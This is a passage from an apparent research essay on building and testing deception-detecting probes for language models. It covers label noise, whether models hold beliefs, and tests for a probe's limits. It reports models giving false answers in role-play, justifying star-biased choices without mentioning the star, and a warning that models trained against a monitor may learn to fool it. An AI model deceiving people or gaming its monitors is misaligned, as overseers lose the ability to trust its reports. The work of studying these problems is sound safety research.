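A probe's measured accuracy also depends on its labels. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.75 and an FPR of 25%, whatever activations it read.

Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the labels they collected. The review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% of those for cases where a model defends its own earlier statements. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category, but the researchers checked only five or ten examples in each.

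Random errors in the training labels do less lasting damage. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the difference between the average "deceptive" and average "honest" activation is half as long but points the same way. The builders need roughly four times as many examples to find it. Systematic errors are worse, because more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. (These calculations are inferences for a probe built from averages.)

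Smith and colleagues describe three ways such systematic errors arise. One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has worked before, not because it wants its owner to believe it needs to go out. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her. To tell a reflex from intentional deception, researchers have to change what the audience knows or believes and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

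Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is deception or fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but also narrated its posture and tone of voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they were likely to meet such system prompts in real use, most models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have prompted these doubts, so the result doesn't prove that the models treated the scenarios as fiction during the role-play.

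A prompt can also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when the prompt asked Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, then "I am Qwen" is a mistake and not a lie, and a good probe should score it as honest.

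Labelling from the model's written reasoning avoids some of this ambiguity, since a written plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. Every positive example also contains written evidence of deception, so a probe that only recognises written plans would look like a working deception detector.

Training a false belief into a model doesn't solve this problem either, because researchers must still check whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their reports. One example is the agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests that sent a home-made return label.

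### Is there a belief for a probe to find?

A more basic problem than labelling is that a lie must contradict a belief, and it isn't obvious that language models have beliefs, or that a belief would appear as a pattern in their activations. B. A. Levinstein and D. A. Herrmann raised empirical and conceptual objections of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024).

Smith and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does predicts its behaviour. Observers can usually guess what a person or animal wants and infer its beliefs from what it does, but with a language model they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. A chatbot's only actions are its statements, so when two of them conflict, nothing else indicates which one it believes.

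On this definition, a model could have beliefs, and deceive, without any internal feature that a probe could read. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The search may often lead it to play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though it has no "discovered attack" variable. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that researchers must first work out how descriptions such as "deceptive" relate to the algorithms a model runs.

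One reply is that a monitor can work without a theory of belief if deceptive activations differ reliably from honest ones. Whether they do has to be tested, but some probes trained on one kind of lie also detect others, which suggests that they sometimes do. Another reply, which Smith and colleagues accept, is that biologists can identify strategic deception in intelligent animals despite similar problems. Neither reply guarantees a signal for every kind of deception, so monitors need careful testing, but together the replies show that the philosophical doubt is not a reason to give up.

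A model may also make a false statement without having access to the fact that contradicts it. Hopkins and colleagues gave models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong answer. Models that chose the starred answer often justified it from the content of the question and never mentioned the star. This may be because whatever produces the justification has no information about why the model chose the answer, though the researchers did not test this. If so, a probe on the justification would find nothing however much of the activation space it read, although a probe at the token where the model chose the answer might still detect the star's influence.

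A model trained against a monitor can learn to change what the monitor reads instead of becoming honest, as Cundy (2025) warns in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*.

### Tests that identify the limit

Builders can find out which of these problems they have by changing one thing at a time. To test for a reading limit, they can train probes on larger and larger subsets of the same activations and measure d′ on new examples. Suppose d′ is 1.79 with 500 readings and 2.18 with 1,000. The saturating formula fits both points and predicts 2.85 at the full width of 8,192. A power law without a ceiling also fits both but predicts 3.9. Builders can check these predictions by reading the full activation, an option neuroscientists lack because they can't record every neuron.

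If d′ is still rising at full width, adding layers or tokens may help. If it has levelled off, the builders should repeat the test with more labelled examples, because too few labels can hide the benefit of reading more activations. They should also avoid reducing the activations with PCA first, because PCA could itself make d′ level off.

Next, the builders can compare the original probe with one trained on the target data, using the same activations and testing on separate examples. If the new probe does well where the original fails, as in Yoo and Skapars' experiment, the signal is present and the original weights are wrong. If the new probe also fails at full width with plenty of labels, either the labels are wrong or the layer has no linear signal. The builders can then try other layers or a nonlinear score.

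But a probe trained on the target data may succeed by learning that dataset's textual cues. Builders can check by removing the cues, or by writing honest and deceptive cases that share the same vocabulary and format. Removing a cue from the text the model reads is safer than only excluding it from the tokens the probe scores, because later activations can carry information about earlier words. Removing an instruction may also stop the deception, so builders have to confirm that the model still deceives. If the probe's accuracy collapses, they should retrain it on the cleaned data before concluding that no other signal exists.

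Even when every reply is identical, the question can indicate which replies are lies. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all of them the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three black-box judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether another model could answer the question gave about 0.82, because models tend to know the same things. A probe would have to beat 0.82 on this dataset to show that it adds information beyond the question.

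To test the labels, builders can take the cases labeled honest that the probe scores highest, mix them with ordinary cases, and have someone judge them all again without seeing the scores or original labels. If many of the supposed false alarms turn out to be deceptive, the builders should correct the labels before paying to store or read more activations.
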